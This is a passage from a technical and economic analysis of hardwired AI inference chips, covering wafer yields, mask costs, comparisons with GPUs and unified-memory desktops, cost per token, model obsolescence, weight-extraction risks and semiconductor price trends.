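The first formula divides the wafer's area by the chip's and subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. The second assumes that defects occur at random, so a chip has (defect density × area) defects on average. The exponential gives the chance that it has none.

The first formula gives about 63 chips per wafer for the HC1, which has an area of 815 square millimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of them work, or about 28. That defect density is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a mature process, and 2025 was TSMC's sixth year of producing 6-nanometre chips in volume. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since about 42 chips work at 0.05 defects per square centimetre and only 12 at 0.2.

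The HC1 is made on a 6-nanometre process, which belongs to the 7-nanometre family, and the closest published wafer price is for 7 nanometres. SemiMedia's *TSMC 1.6nm pricing up 50% amid rising chip costs* (2025) lists that price as about $10,000, compared with $16,000 at 5 nanometres. At $10,000 per wafer, a working chip like the HC1 costs about $359, or $45 per billion parameters. Large customers such as Apple probably pay less per wafer, and a startup may pay more.

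TSMC's prices are also rising. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) expected prices for 3 to 7 nanometre processes to rise by single-digit percentages in 2026. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* confirms TSMC has told clients to expect higher prices at 7 nanometres and below. Each 10% rise adds about $36 to the cost of the chip.

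### Losing fewer chips to defects

More than half of the $359 pays for chips that don't work. Makers of large processors usually recover many faulty chips by including spare blocks that can replace the defective ones. This is harder on a hardwired chip, because every block holds different weights and a spare would need the weights of whichever block failed.

The chip might work despite some defects. One wrong weight among 8 billion may hardly affect the model, although someone would have to test that for each kind of fault. In the HNLPU, the weight circuits take up 69% of the chip. If the HC1 had the same proportions and defects in its weight circuits did no harm, only the other 31% would have to be free of defects. The yield would then rise to 78% and the cost would fall to about $204.

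A designer could also reduce the cost by dividing the HC1 into four chips of 204 square millimetres. About 300 of these would fit on a wafer and 245 would work, at $41 each, so a set of four would cost $163. The four patterns could lie side by side on the same masks, so the design would not need more of them. The saving would be a little smaller in practice, because the chips would need circuits to communicate with each other and the machine would have more parts to assemble.

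### From a chip to a machine

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* prices packaging and testing at $12 for a single chip in a simple package and $53 for eight chips joined by an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A chip as large as the HC1 that draws up to 200 watts needs a better package, so the table uses $50. The memory and board prices are assumptions.

| Item | Cost |
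|---|---|
| Chip like the HC1 | $359 |
| Package and testing | $50 |
| 8 GB of memory for the KV cache, at $10 per gigabyte | $80 |
| Board, small host processor, power supply, cooling and case | $150 |
| Total | $639 |
| Price at a gross margin of 40% | $1,065 |

The last row divides the total by 0.6, because a gross margin is a share of the selling price. Eight gigabytes would hold about 60,000 tokens of cache for Llama 3.1 8B.

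So a machine with one hardwired chip could sell for about as much as a cheap personal computer, before its share of the one-time costs. But even $5,000 would not buy a machine that holds a large model. At that price and the same margin, the maker can spend $3,000 on parts. After the memory, board and other shared items, that pays for six chips, which together hold 48 billion parameters. Tolerating defects or using smaller chips might raise the total to between 80 and 100 billion. Even gpt-oss-120b would not quite fit, and Kimi K2 would need 130 chips like the HC1, or about $46,700 of silicon.

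### Why a new set of masks costs so much

Each layer of a chip needs its own mask, and SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* counts more than 60 layers in the newest processes. Engineers' salaries are another one-time cost. The University of Cambridge's *ASIC Costs* gives a modest example at 45 nanometres, an old process, with ten hardware engineers for six months, 20 software engineers for a year and a $3 million mask set. The total is just over $8 million before the factory has processed a wafer.

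Masks cost much more at 5 nanometres, where *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* puts a full set at about $30 million. At that price, the 200 or more sets that the direct method needs come to the $6 billion mentioned earlier. Even the masks for the HNLPU's 16 chips would cost $480 million if each chip needed a complete set.

The remaining saving comes from sharing masks between chips. A factory prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using masks that reflect the light instead of letting it through and cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. The HNLPU's weight wires are in the upper metal layers and are thick enough to print with older equipment, so the 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the extreme ultraviolet ones.

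The paper's totals show how the cost grows. Masks for the first version cost $64.6 million. A weight update replaces only the ten masks that differ on each chip, at $36.9 million for all 16 chips. The shared masks must account for the difference of $27.7 million, so:

mask cost ≈ $27.7 million + $2.3 million × number of different chips

Each of the ten changing masks costs about $230,000. Taalas claims that only two layers change in its design. If so, the masks for a new set of weights would cost less than half a million dollars per chip, even at 5-nanometre prices.

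Masks make up about a third of the HNLPU's total of $184 million. The other $119.4 million covers wafers, testing, packaging, licensed circuits, design tools and services. Some of that pays for building the first system and would be spent again on each further machine. For an update, the non-mask costs drop to $7.4 million and the total to $44.3 million. A January 2026 revision of *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* lowers the $184 million total to between $59.5 million and $123.5 million.

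### Dividing the one-time cost

The next table divides the HNLPU estimates by the number of machines sold. All but the revised estimate come from the original version of the paper, which also prices the method for four other models, including QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Design | One-time cost | Per machine, 10,000 sold | 100,000 sold | 1 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
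| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | $38 million | $3,800 | $380 | $38 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | $69 million | $6,900 | $690 | $69 |
| gpt-oss-120b, original estimate | $184 million | $18,400 | $1,840 | $184 |
| gpt-oss-120b, revised estimate | $59.5–123.5 million | $5,950–12,350 | $595–1,235 | $59–124 |
| gpt-oss-120b, weight update | $44.3 million | $4,430 | $443 | $44 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | $353 million | $35,300 | $3,530 | $353 |
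| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | $462 million | $46,200 | $4,620 | $462 |
| gpt-oss-120b, one multiplier per weight | $6 billion | $600,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |

The estimate for the smallest model may be low. Subtracting $30 million for a full mask set leaves only about $8 million for everything else, compared with $119 million for gpt-oss-120b. But Taalas says it developed the HC1 for about $30 million in total, on a process with cheaper masks.

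If 10,000 machines are made, each one's share of the one-time cost would equal most or all of the price of a personal computer, even for the smallest model. If a million are made, that share matters little for any design except the one with a multiplier per weight. A million is a lot for one kind of machine that runs a single model, but not for a popular consumer product.

Silicon, by contrast, costs the same per machine however many the maker sells. At $16,000 per wafer and 0.1 defects per square centimetre, each of the HNLPU's chips would cost about $590, so every machine would contain $9,400 of silicon. Adding another chip to the design costs $2.3 million once for masks and $590 in each machine, so beyond about 4,000 machines the added silicon costs more than the masks.

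For large models, then, selling in high volume spreads the cost of the masks across many buyers but doesn't remove the cost of the silicon. A million buyers would reduce the one-time cost for Kimi K2 to $462 each, but each buyer would still need tens of thousands of dollars' worth of chips.

### Can an old process make a $165 device?

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* proposes using a 28-nanometre process to avoid expensive wafers and masks. It projects a unit cost of $165, excluding the one-time cost, for a device that runs the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. If that were right, hardwired models would be much cheaper than the figures above, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

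The paper allows 0.12 square micrometres for each stored bit. At 4 bits per weight, the model has 28 billion bits, which take up 3,360 square millimetres. Adding 40% for wiring and then 15% for control circuits brings the total to 5,410 square millimetres. But the paper bases the device's price on an area of 3,680 square millimetres, and explains the reduction only as "post-optimization". That leaves less than 10% of the area for everything except storage. The problem is more obvious in the paper's smaller device, for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, where the final area is 520 square millimetres but the bits alone would fill 528.

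A more cautious version triples the reduced area to allow for wiring and arrives at 7,885 square millimetres. Tripling the raw storage area instead and adding 15% for control gives 11,592 square millimetres.

The chip prices are also inconsistent. The paper divides the 7-billion-parameter device into eight chiplets (small chips that share a package) of 460 square millimetres and prices them at $14 each. It prices the single 520-square-millimetre chip at $52, nearly four times as much for a chip only 13% larger. For chiplets to cost $14 each, a $4,500 wafer would have to supply about 320 working ones. Only about 122 fit on a wafer, so each would cost $37 even if none had a defect.

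The paper's 75% yield for the larger chip implies 0.055 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 78% of the chiplets work and each costs about $48. The table below uses this price and the paper's $53 for the interposer, assembly and testing, although more chiplets would need a larger interposer.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter device | Area | Chiplets | Silicon | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
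| As published | 3,680 mm² | 8 | $112 | $165 |
| Same area, corrected chiplet price | 3,680 mm² | 8 | $381 | $434 |
| With the paper's stated overheads | 5,410 mm² | 12 | $571 | $624 |
| With the cautious wiring estimate | 11,592 mm² | 26 | $1,238 | $1,291 |

The paper's one-time cost of $250 per device at 10,000 sold also needs correcting, because it covers only one set of masks, at $2–3 million. Each chiplet holds different layers of the model, and in this design the weights determine the logic gates as well as the wires, so the chiplets can't share most of their masks. A full set for each of the eight chiplets would cost $16–24 million in total, or $1,600 to $2,400 per device.

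Even $624 is probably too low, because the area estimate covers only a ROM. Elsewhere in the paper, every weight has its own arithmetic circuit of 243 gates. Seven billion of those circuits would contain 1.7 trillion gates. At the paper's leakage figure of 10 nanowatts per gate, they would draw 17 kilowatts while idle, but the paper gives roughly 1 watt for the whole device. Seven billion weights would also take about 10,500 square millimetres at 5 nanometres, and much more at 28, based on the HNLPU team's estimate of the area for one multiplier per weight.

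The paper's hardware test also suggests that giving every weight its own circuit is expensive. On a reprogrammable chip, a small network with 16,384 hardwired weights needed 15 times as much logic as a conventional version and didn't fit on the chip. A ROM with fewer arithmetic circuits, shared among the weights, would avoid this, but it would be slower than the paper's design and somewhat larger than the ROM alone.

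Storing weights is more expensive on an old process. A 28-nanometre wafer costs less than half as much as a 7-nanometre one, but with the stated overheads each square millimetre stores only about an eighth as many parameters as the HC1. At equal defect density, the silicon costs $82 per billion parameters, compared with $31 for the HC1. The HC1 also processes attention and stores the KV cache, which the 28-nanometre device leaves to the host computer.

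### How long the chip stays useful

A machine's hourly cost depends on how long it is used. The $3,000 machine costs about 11 cents an hour over three years, but it would cost 34 cents an hour if its owner replaced it after one year and $2.55 if it lasted only seven weeks.

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI, found in 2026 that the leading model held its place for a median of about seven weeks. Even Taalas's claimed two-month turnaround is longer than that, so if a chip were made from the leading model, another model would probably have taken the lead by the time the first buyer switched the chip on.

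But a model that loses first place still works, and its successor may be only slightly better. The HNLPU team assumes a three-year life with new weights every year. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* recommends hardwired chips for products that change every one or two years, though it concedes that Llama 3.1 came out three months after Llama 3. It compares suitable models to the long-term-support versions of Linux, which makers of embedded devices choose because they stay the same.

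Frequent updates also divide sales among more versions. A company that sold a million machines a year and changed the model every seven weeks would sell about 135,000 of each version. If the model fit on one chip, $2.3 million of new masks would add only $17 to the cost of each machine. A model spread across 130 chips would need $300 million of masks, which would add about $2,200 per machine.

Cheap mask changes help the manufacturer more than the owner. The new weights can't be loaded onto the old chip, so the owner has to buy another one. If the chip came in a replaceable cartridge, the owner could keep the memory, power supply and case. In the one-chip machine above, the chip and its package cost $409, so a new cartridge would sell for about $680. Replacing all 16 HNLPU chips would cost over $9,000 each time.

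The new model must also fit the old circuits, because this kind of update can change the weights but not the number or size of the layers. The HNLPU paper lists more flexible updates as future work. Kimi K2.6 might fit because it kept Kimi K2's layer count and type of attention. Kimi K3 changed both, so it would need a new design and a full set of masks.

A new adapter doesn't require a new chip, but there is little reason to expect one as small as BitROM's to upgrade a model to the next generation. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* suggests going further by keeping the attention weights, which are 30 to 40% of the total, in rewritable SRAM. By the paper's estimate, such a chip would retain 70 to 80% of the energy saving. But its storage figures put SRAM at two and a half times the area of ROM per bit, so the whole model would need 45 to 60% more area. Nobody has shown how much of a newer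 model's improvement an owner could get by changing only the attention weights.

For many jobs, an old model would be good enough. A system that drafts contracts as well as the best lawyers doesn't get worse when a better one appears, and with a search tool it can look up recent laws and facts. Obsolescence matters more in competitive work, such as trading or defending a network, where a rival's newer model makes the old one less valuable. A serious flaw in the model would also be a problem, because the maker can filter its output or add an adapter but can't correct the weights.

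## Compare it with an ordinary computer and a shared server

The alternatives to a single-model chip are a general-purpose computer, on which the owner can load any open model, and a share of a data-centre server, which customers pay for by the token. With either, a user can switch to a better model without buying a new chip.

### What ordinary machines run now

Memory capacity determines which models an ordinary computer can hold, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it runs them. Nvidia's top consumer GPU, the RTX 5090, has very fast memory but only 32 gigabytes of it. Apple's Mac Studio, Nvidia's DGX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo are small desktops with unified memory, a large pool that the processor and graphics circuits share.

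None of them is cheap now, because a memory shortage has pushed up prices. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* lists the cheapest at $4,999 for the card alone. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, expects further rises. The DGX Spark launched at about $4,000. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, now lists it at $6,995 with the same 128 gigabytes of memory, a new version with half the memory at $4,999, and a 128-gigabyte machine with an AMD chip at $3,650.

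The other prices and specifications in the table come from Engadget's *AMD prices its Ryzen AI Halo PC at $3,999*, Lilly's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (2026), Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* and Dent's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* (2026). The last two columns show the bandwidth divided by the bytes needed per token. Each token needs about 17 gigabytes for Qwen 3.8 27B, a conventional model from Alibaba, at 4 bits per weight, and about 5 gigabytes for gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI released it.

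| Machine | Price | Memory | Bandwidth | Upper limit for Qwen 3.8 27B, tokens a second | Upper limit for gpt-oss-120b, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (card only) | from $4,999 | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 106 | does not fit |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | from $2,499 | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | 36 | 123 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | $11,299 | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 71 | 240 |
| DGX Spark | $6,995 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 16 | 55 |
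| Ryzen AI Halo | $3,999 or $7,299 | 128 or 192 GB | about 273 GB/s | 16 | 55 |

The Halo's bandwidth is an estimate for the larger version. It assumes a 256-bit connection to memory, the width that HotHardware's *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review* gives for Dell's version of the DGX Spark.

Real speeds depend heavily on the inference engine, the software that runs the model. In Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, one RTX 5090 generated 20 tokens a second with one engine and almost three times as many with another. With a third engine, it took about 30 minutes to start answering a very long prompt. The card has little memory left for a KV cache once the weights are loaded, so the two better engines allowed contexts of only about 32,000 and 38,000 tokens, although the model can handle 262,000.

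Two cards solved the context problem and generated 70 to 80 tokens a second. Multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, raised the speed to 100 to 110. The complete computer would cost over $13,000.

The unified-memory machines are slower with conventional models but can hold much larger ones. NVIDIA lists gpt-oss-120b among the models that one DGX Spark can run, and the 128-gigabyte Halo can hold it too. *Ryzen AI Halo Review* (Funk, 2026) found the Halo slightly slower than its competitors. *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo* (Eng, 2026) claims that the 192-gigabyte version runs models of up to 300 billion weights. At 4 bits each, that many weights would fill 150 of the 160 gigabytes available to the graphics circuits, leaving 10 for the cache and everything else.

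Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compares the M5 Ultra with Dell's version of the DGX Spark. With Qwen 3.8 27B, the Mac finished a set of agent tasks in just under half the time and used 16% less energy. The Mac has over four times the bandwidth, but those tasks consist mostly of reading prompts, which depends more on arithmetic. The Mac also ran two of the strongest open models of late 2026, GLM 5.3 Flash at 4 bits per weight and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 2. One DGX Spark can't hold either, but a linked pair can. The pair read the longest DeepSeek prompts in under five minutes, while the Mac took 10 to 25.

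These tests measured speed, so they don't show how much quality the models lost. gpt-oss-120b lost none, because OpenAI released it at about 4 bits. NVIDIA claims that its own 4-bit format keeps accuracy high while using about 40% less memory than 8 bits, which is plausible but comes from the seller. The quality of the 2-bit DeepSeek is more doubtful, because ordinary models usually need three or four bits. At 4 bits, its 552 billion weights would take 276 gigabytes, slightly more than this Mac can hold.

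### Memory is cheaper than hardwired silicon

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* puts the August price of 32 gigabytes of desktop memory at about $392. Storing a billion 4-bit weights takes half a gigabyte, or about $6 at that price. On a chip like the HC1, the same weights take $45 of silicon. So even during a shortage, ordinary memory costs about a seventh as much per weight.

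That difference matters more as models grow. At the parts prices used earlier, a hardwired machine for Qwen 3.8 27B would need four chips and sell for about $3,100 before its share of the one-time cost, which is competitive with the machines in the table. A hardwired gpt-oss-120b would need 15 chips and sell for about $10,600, while the $3,650 AMD machine can hold the same model and be switched to another.

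Better software can also make an ordinary computer faster after its owner has bought it. A newer inference engine tripled the Mac's average generation speed with GLM 5.3 Flash. A hardwired machine is worth its price only if it is much faster or uses much less energy, and its owner needs the extra speed or the energy savings.

### Cost per token depends on use

The hardware cost of a token is:

cost per token = hardware price ÷ (lifetime in seconds × share of time in use × tokens per second)

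The next table assumes a three-year life, or 94.6 million seconds. It uses speeds of 50 tokens a second for the AMD machine, close to its theoretical limit, and a round 1,000 for the hardwired gpt-oss-120b, a little below the HNLPU's speed for one stream. The shared server is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that such racks sell for several million dollars each, and the table assumes $4 million. The rack's speed comes from NVIDIA's benchmark table, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*.

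| Machine and model | Price | Tokens a second | Cost per million tokens at 1% use | At 10% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD machine, gpt-oss-120b | $3,650 | 50 | $77 | $7.72 | $0.96 |
| Hardwired machine, gpt-oss-120b | $10,600 | 1,000 | $11.20 | $1.12 | $0.14 |
| Shared rack, gpt-oss-120b | $4 million | 1,046,150 | $4.04 | $0.40 | $0.05 |
| One-chip hardwired machine, Llama 3.1 8B | $1,065 | 17,000 | $0.07 | $0.007 | $0.0008 |

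The table leaves out electricity and staff. These would add about one cent per million tokens to the rack's cost at 80% use, based on the power and operating costs assumed in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026). The hardwired prices leave out the one-time cost, which would add $380 to each Llama machine if the maker sold 100,000.

A fair comparison sets a personal machine at 1% or 10% use against a rack at 80%. For gpt-oss-120b, the hardwired machine then costs 22 to 220 times as much per token as the rack. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one chip, so its machine costs only 7 cents per million tokens even at 1% use. That is about the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a far better model, on the rack at 80% use.

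Customers who use a model through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a provider's servers, pay the provider's price rather than its hardware cost. Engadget repeats AMD's assumption that a developer pays $773 a month for 6 million tokens a day, or about $4.30 per million. AMD chose this example to sell the Halo, and the price probably reflects an expensive closed model. Matsuoka puts the serving price of GLM-5.2, an open model much larger than gpt-oss-120b, at roughly a sixth of the price of closed flagships. A sixth of AMD's figure is about 70 cents per million tokens, which is probably too high for gpt-oss-120b.

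At 70 cents per million tokens, the hardwired machine pays for itself if it is in use 16% of the time, generating almost 14 million tokens a day. The AMD machine never pays for itself at that price, because its hardware alone costs 77 cents per million tokens even at full use. At $4.30, the hardwired machine breaks even at under 3% use and the AMD machine at 18%, but a buyer who currently pays that price would be switching to a worse model.

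AMD's claim that the Halo could pay for itself within six months assumes that it handles six million tokens a day. That is an average of 69 a second over 24 hours, more than the Halo could generate with gpt-oss-120b. The claim holds only if most of those tokens are in prompts, which the machine can process faster than it generates text.

### Why a fast personal chip is mostly idle

An owner doesn't have more work for a chip just because it is faster. The HC1 would generate 6 million tokens in under six minutes and could then sit idle for the rest of the day. Someone who read its output for eight hours at 5 tokens a second would read 144,000 tokens, which the chip would generate in less than nine seconds.

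A provider avoids this by pooling customers, so the hardware can serve one person while another is reading or asleep. Matsuoka cites a study in which identical H100 hardware cost from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens, depending on how busy it was and how quickly requests arrived.

Running agents constantly is the clearest way to keep a personal chip busy. The HC1's 17,000 tokens a second would be enough to give 170 agents 100 tokens a second each, if they took turns. But even with only 2,000 tokens of context per agent, their caches would take up about 46 gigabytes, far more than the chip's SRAM could hold.

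Other owners may accept idle hardware because they need quick answers. Generating 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes 6.7 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 1.2 seconds at 17,000. A robot may need an answer within a fraction of a second, even when its network connection fails. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* lists cars and robots among the best uses for hardwired chips, mainly because the chips save energy. For a battery-powered machine, low power use could matter more than the cost per token.

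Privacy and offline use are also good reasons to own the hardware. Apple sells the Mac Studio partly on a promise of "complete privacy" without a charge for every token, as quoted in International Business Times' *5 New Things to Know About Apple's New Mac Studio*. Matsuoka thinks privacy or national control can justify hardware that is used too little to pay for itself. But a Mac or a DGX Spark keeps data just as private as a hardwired chip, so these reasons for owning hardware don't favour a fixed model.

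### Would a developer sell its best model this way?

A developer that sells a hardwired chip gives the buyer a physical copy of the weights. Someone with the right equipment could take the chip apart and read the weights. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* describes stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and reconstructing the circuit from the images.

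According to the paper's abstract, this costs over $50,000, compared with $2,000 for copying weights from ordinary hardware. The $50,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the details. The equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent, so $50,000 would cover only five to ten days' rental. The work takes three to six months for a 28-nanometre chip, and renting for that long would cost about $450,000 to $1.8 million, before salaries.

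Even $2 million is little compared with the value of a frontier model. Matsuoka estimates that training one costs about $1.5 billion in 2026, so a $2 million extraction would cost 0.13% as much. A model with a trillion weights would need about 130 chips like the HC1, all with different contents. Reading them at $2 million each would cost $260 million, about a sixth of the training cost, but the real total should be far lower because the same equipment could read every chip. An attacker has to succeed only once, because copying the extracted weights costs almost nothing.

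Newer chips have finer features, which makes them harder to photograph. But if the designers keep the weights in a few metal layers, an attacker knows where to look. The HNLPU's weight wires are also relatively thick, so they may be among the easier parts of the chip to read. An attacker's copy wouldn't have to be perfect, since a model can probably tolerate some wrong weights.

Fixed weights produce repeatable patterns in the chip's power use, and an attacker who recorded enough of them might be able to work out the weights statistically without opening the chip. The paper lists about $70,000 of equipment for this. The method is proven for secret keys of 128 to 256 bits, but extracting billions of weights would require new techniques. Adding random noise to the power use would make the attack harder, but would increase the chip's area and power by 10 to 20%.

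For models that cost over $50 million to train, the paper recommends further protection, such as secure boot, which lets a device start only with approved software. Secure boot can stop someone from running the chip without permission, but it doesn't hide a pattern of wires from a microscope. A designer could encrypt weights in an ordinary ROM and decrypt them as the chip reads them, though this would take extra circuits and energy. But in a design like the HNLPU, the positions of the wires encode the weights, so there is no stored file to encrypt.

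A competitor could also use the chip as intended and train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. A single chip as fast as the HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day, and the developer would have no usage logs to help detect the copying.

So a developer with a closed frontier model has strong reasons not to sell it on a chip. Licence fees would have to cover the risk as well as the cost of training. Recovering $1.5 billion from a million machines would require a fee of $1,500 on each, more than the price of the one-chip computer. An older model is a more likely product because its weights lose value as competitors catch up. Open models like the HC1's are the easiest choice, since anyone can already download their weights.

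A government or company could still put a closed model on hardwired chips and keep the machines in guarded buildings. That would protect the weights better, but most people couldn't own such a machine.

### What happens when the model has a fault

If a developer discovers that a model on its own servers gives dangerous instructions or can be tricked into ignoring its rules, it can replace the model for every customer at once. It can't do that for hardwired chips it has sold. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* recommends such chips for stable uses, including medical diagnosis and legal document analysis, where a fault that nobody can fully correct could do serious harm.

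A new adapter might correct part of the model's behaviour, but the owner has to install it. Most people would probably accept a correction to a faulty medical assistant, but someone who bought the chip for a dangerous ability would not accept one that removed it. An owner who can make adapters could also train away the model's refusals. The maker could block this by designing the chip to accept only adapters that carry the maker's digital signature, as long as nobody found a way around the signature check. This would also prevent honest owners from adapting the model to their own work.

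The chip could instead require a new permission code every month and stop working without one. The maker could then withdraw a dangerous model, but the machine would depend on the maker and on a network connection, and independence from both is one of the main reasons to own it. Without such a lock, a recall depends on owners sending their chips back. That would still be more practical than recalling a published file of weights, because the maker knows how many chips it has made. But if someone had already extracted the weights from one chip, collecting the others would achieve little.

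## Project the hardware

A superhuman model may be years away, and hardware will improve in the meantime. How much that lowers the price of a copy depends on what the copy needs most. Arithmetic has been getting cheaper quickly for more than a decade, but storage has improved much more slowly, and in 2026 memory became several times as expensive within a year.

### Arithmetic per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the 49% mostly reflects one change of chip generation. A longer trend is safer for a ten-year projection. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI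 chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year.

Both figures are based on peak arithmetic speed, and a desktop running one copy of a model has more of that than it can use. Running Kimi K2 at 100 tokens a second takes 6.5 trillion operations a second. An RTX 5090 can do hundreds of trillions, but doubling that would not help, because the card has 32 gigabytes of memory and the model's weights take up 520 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

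Memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* calls this gap the memory wall. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025), which summarizes that study, reports that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four.

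The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. But the index totals all the chips sold, so it doesn't measure the gain per dollar and is a poor guide to a machine that serves one person.

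### Transistors are barely getting cheaper

The key figure for a hardwired chip is the cost of the silicon that holds one weight. This cost depends on the price of the wafer and on how many transistors or wires fit into a square millimetre.

TSMC advertised about 1.8 times the logic density of its 7-nanometre process for its 5-nanometre process, and about 1.6 times the logic density of 5 nanometres for the main version of its 3-nanometre process. For 2 nanometres it advertises only about 1.15 times the density of 3 nanometres, for a chip that mixes logic with other circuits. SRAM has shrunk far less. A cell takes up 0.027 square micrometres at 7 nanometres, 0.021 at both 5 and 3, and about 0.0175 at 2.

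The next table combines these densities with wafer prices. The first two prices come from SemiMedia, and the 3-nanometre price is a rough figure from press reports. The 2-nanometre price ranges from 10% above the 3-nanometre price to the rumoured $30,000.

| Process | In volume production | Logic density | SRAM density | Wafer price | Cost per logic transistor | Cost per SRAM bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
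| 7 nm | 2018 | 1 | 1 | $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 1.8 | 1.3 | $16,000 | 0.89 | 1.24 |
| 3 nm | 2022–23 | 2.9 | 1.3 | about $20,000 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3.3 | 1.5 | $22,000–30,000 | 0.66–0.91 | 1.4–1.9 |

Moving from 7 to 2 nanometres makes a transistor at most a third cheaper, or about 5% a year. It also makes an SRAM bit 40 to 90% more expensive, so a designer who wants to keep the weights in SRAM would do better to stay on an old process. TSMC plans its next full step, A14, for 2028 and promises roughly another 20% in density, so the cost trend looks unlikely to recover soon.

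ROM density has grown faster than SRAM density. The figures given earlier for standard ROM rise from 0.36 megabytes per square millimetre at 65 nanometres to 4.3 at 7 nanometres, or about 23% a year over some 12 years. Below 7 nanometres, ROM will probably follow logic scaling more closely than SRAM does, because a ROM cell is one transistor and a connection. This projection is based on the cell's structure, not on a measured trend.

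A new manufacturing process may help even less when weights are stored in wiring. The HNLPU's thick weight wires shrink little from one generation to the next. Large gains for hardwired chips will have to come mostly from better circuits, such as those Taalas plans to use to go from the HC1's 8 billion weights per chip to 20 billion.

### DRAM before the shortage

DRAM improvement had already slowed before 2026. Ma and Patterson report that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but that the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years, which works out to growth of less than 15% a year.

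The price of ordinary memory still fell. A gigabyte of DDR4, the generation before DDR5, cost 46% less in 2025 than in 2022, a drop of about 19% a year. HBM cost 35% more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ma and Patterson expect both trends to continue in the long run, despite the price surge of 2026.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The average price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 memory kit rose from $191 in August 2025 to $1,118 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* puts the contract price of a single 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments grew only about 4%.

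The manufacturers had moved production to HBM for AI chips, which left less ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports the chairman's estimate that wafer supply trails demand by more than 20% and that adding supply takes four to five years. Data-centre buyers can outbid almost everyone else. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

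SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, gives the most pessimistic forecasts. TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history. In August he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reported in October that the company still held that view and that long-term agreements already covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

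A company that sells memory under long contracts benefits when customers fear a shortage, so these forecasts deserve some skepticism. The bank UBS expects undersupply until at least the second quarter of 2028, which is also when Samsung and Micron plan to start production at new plants.

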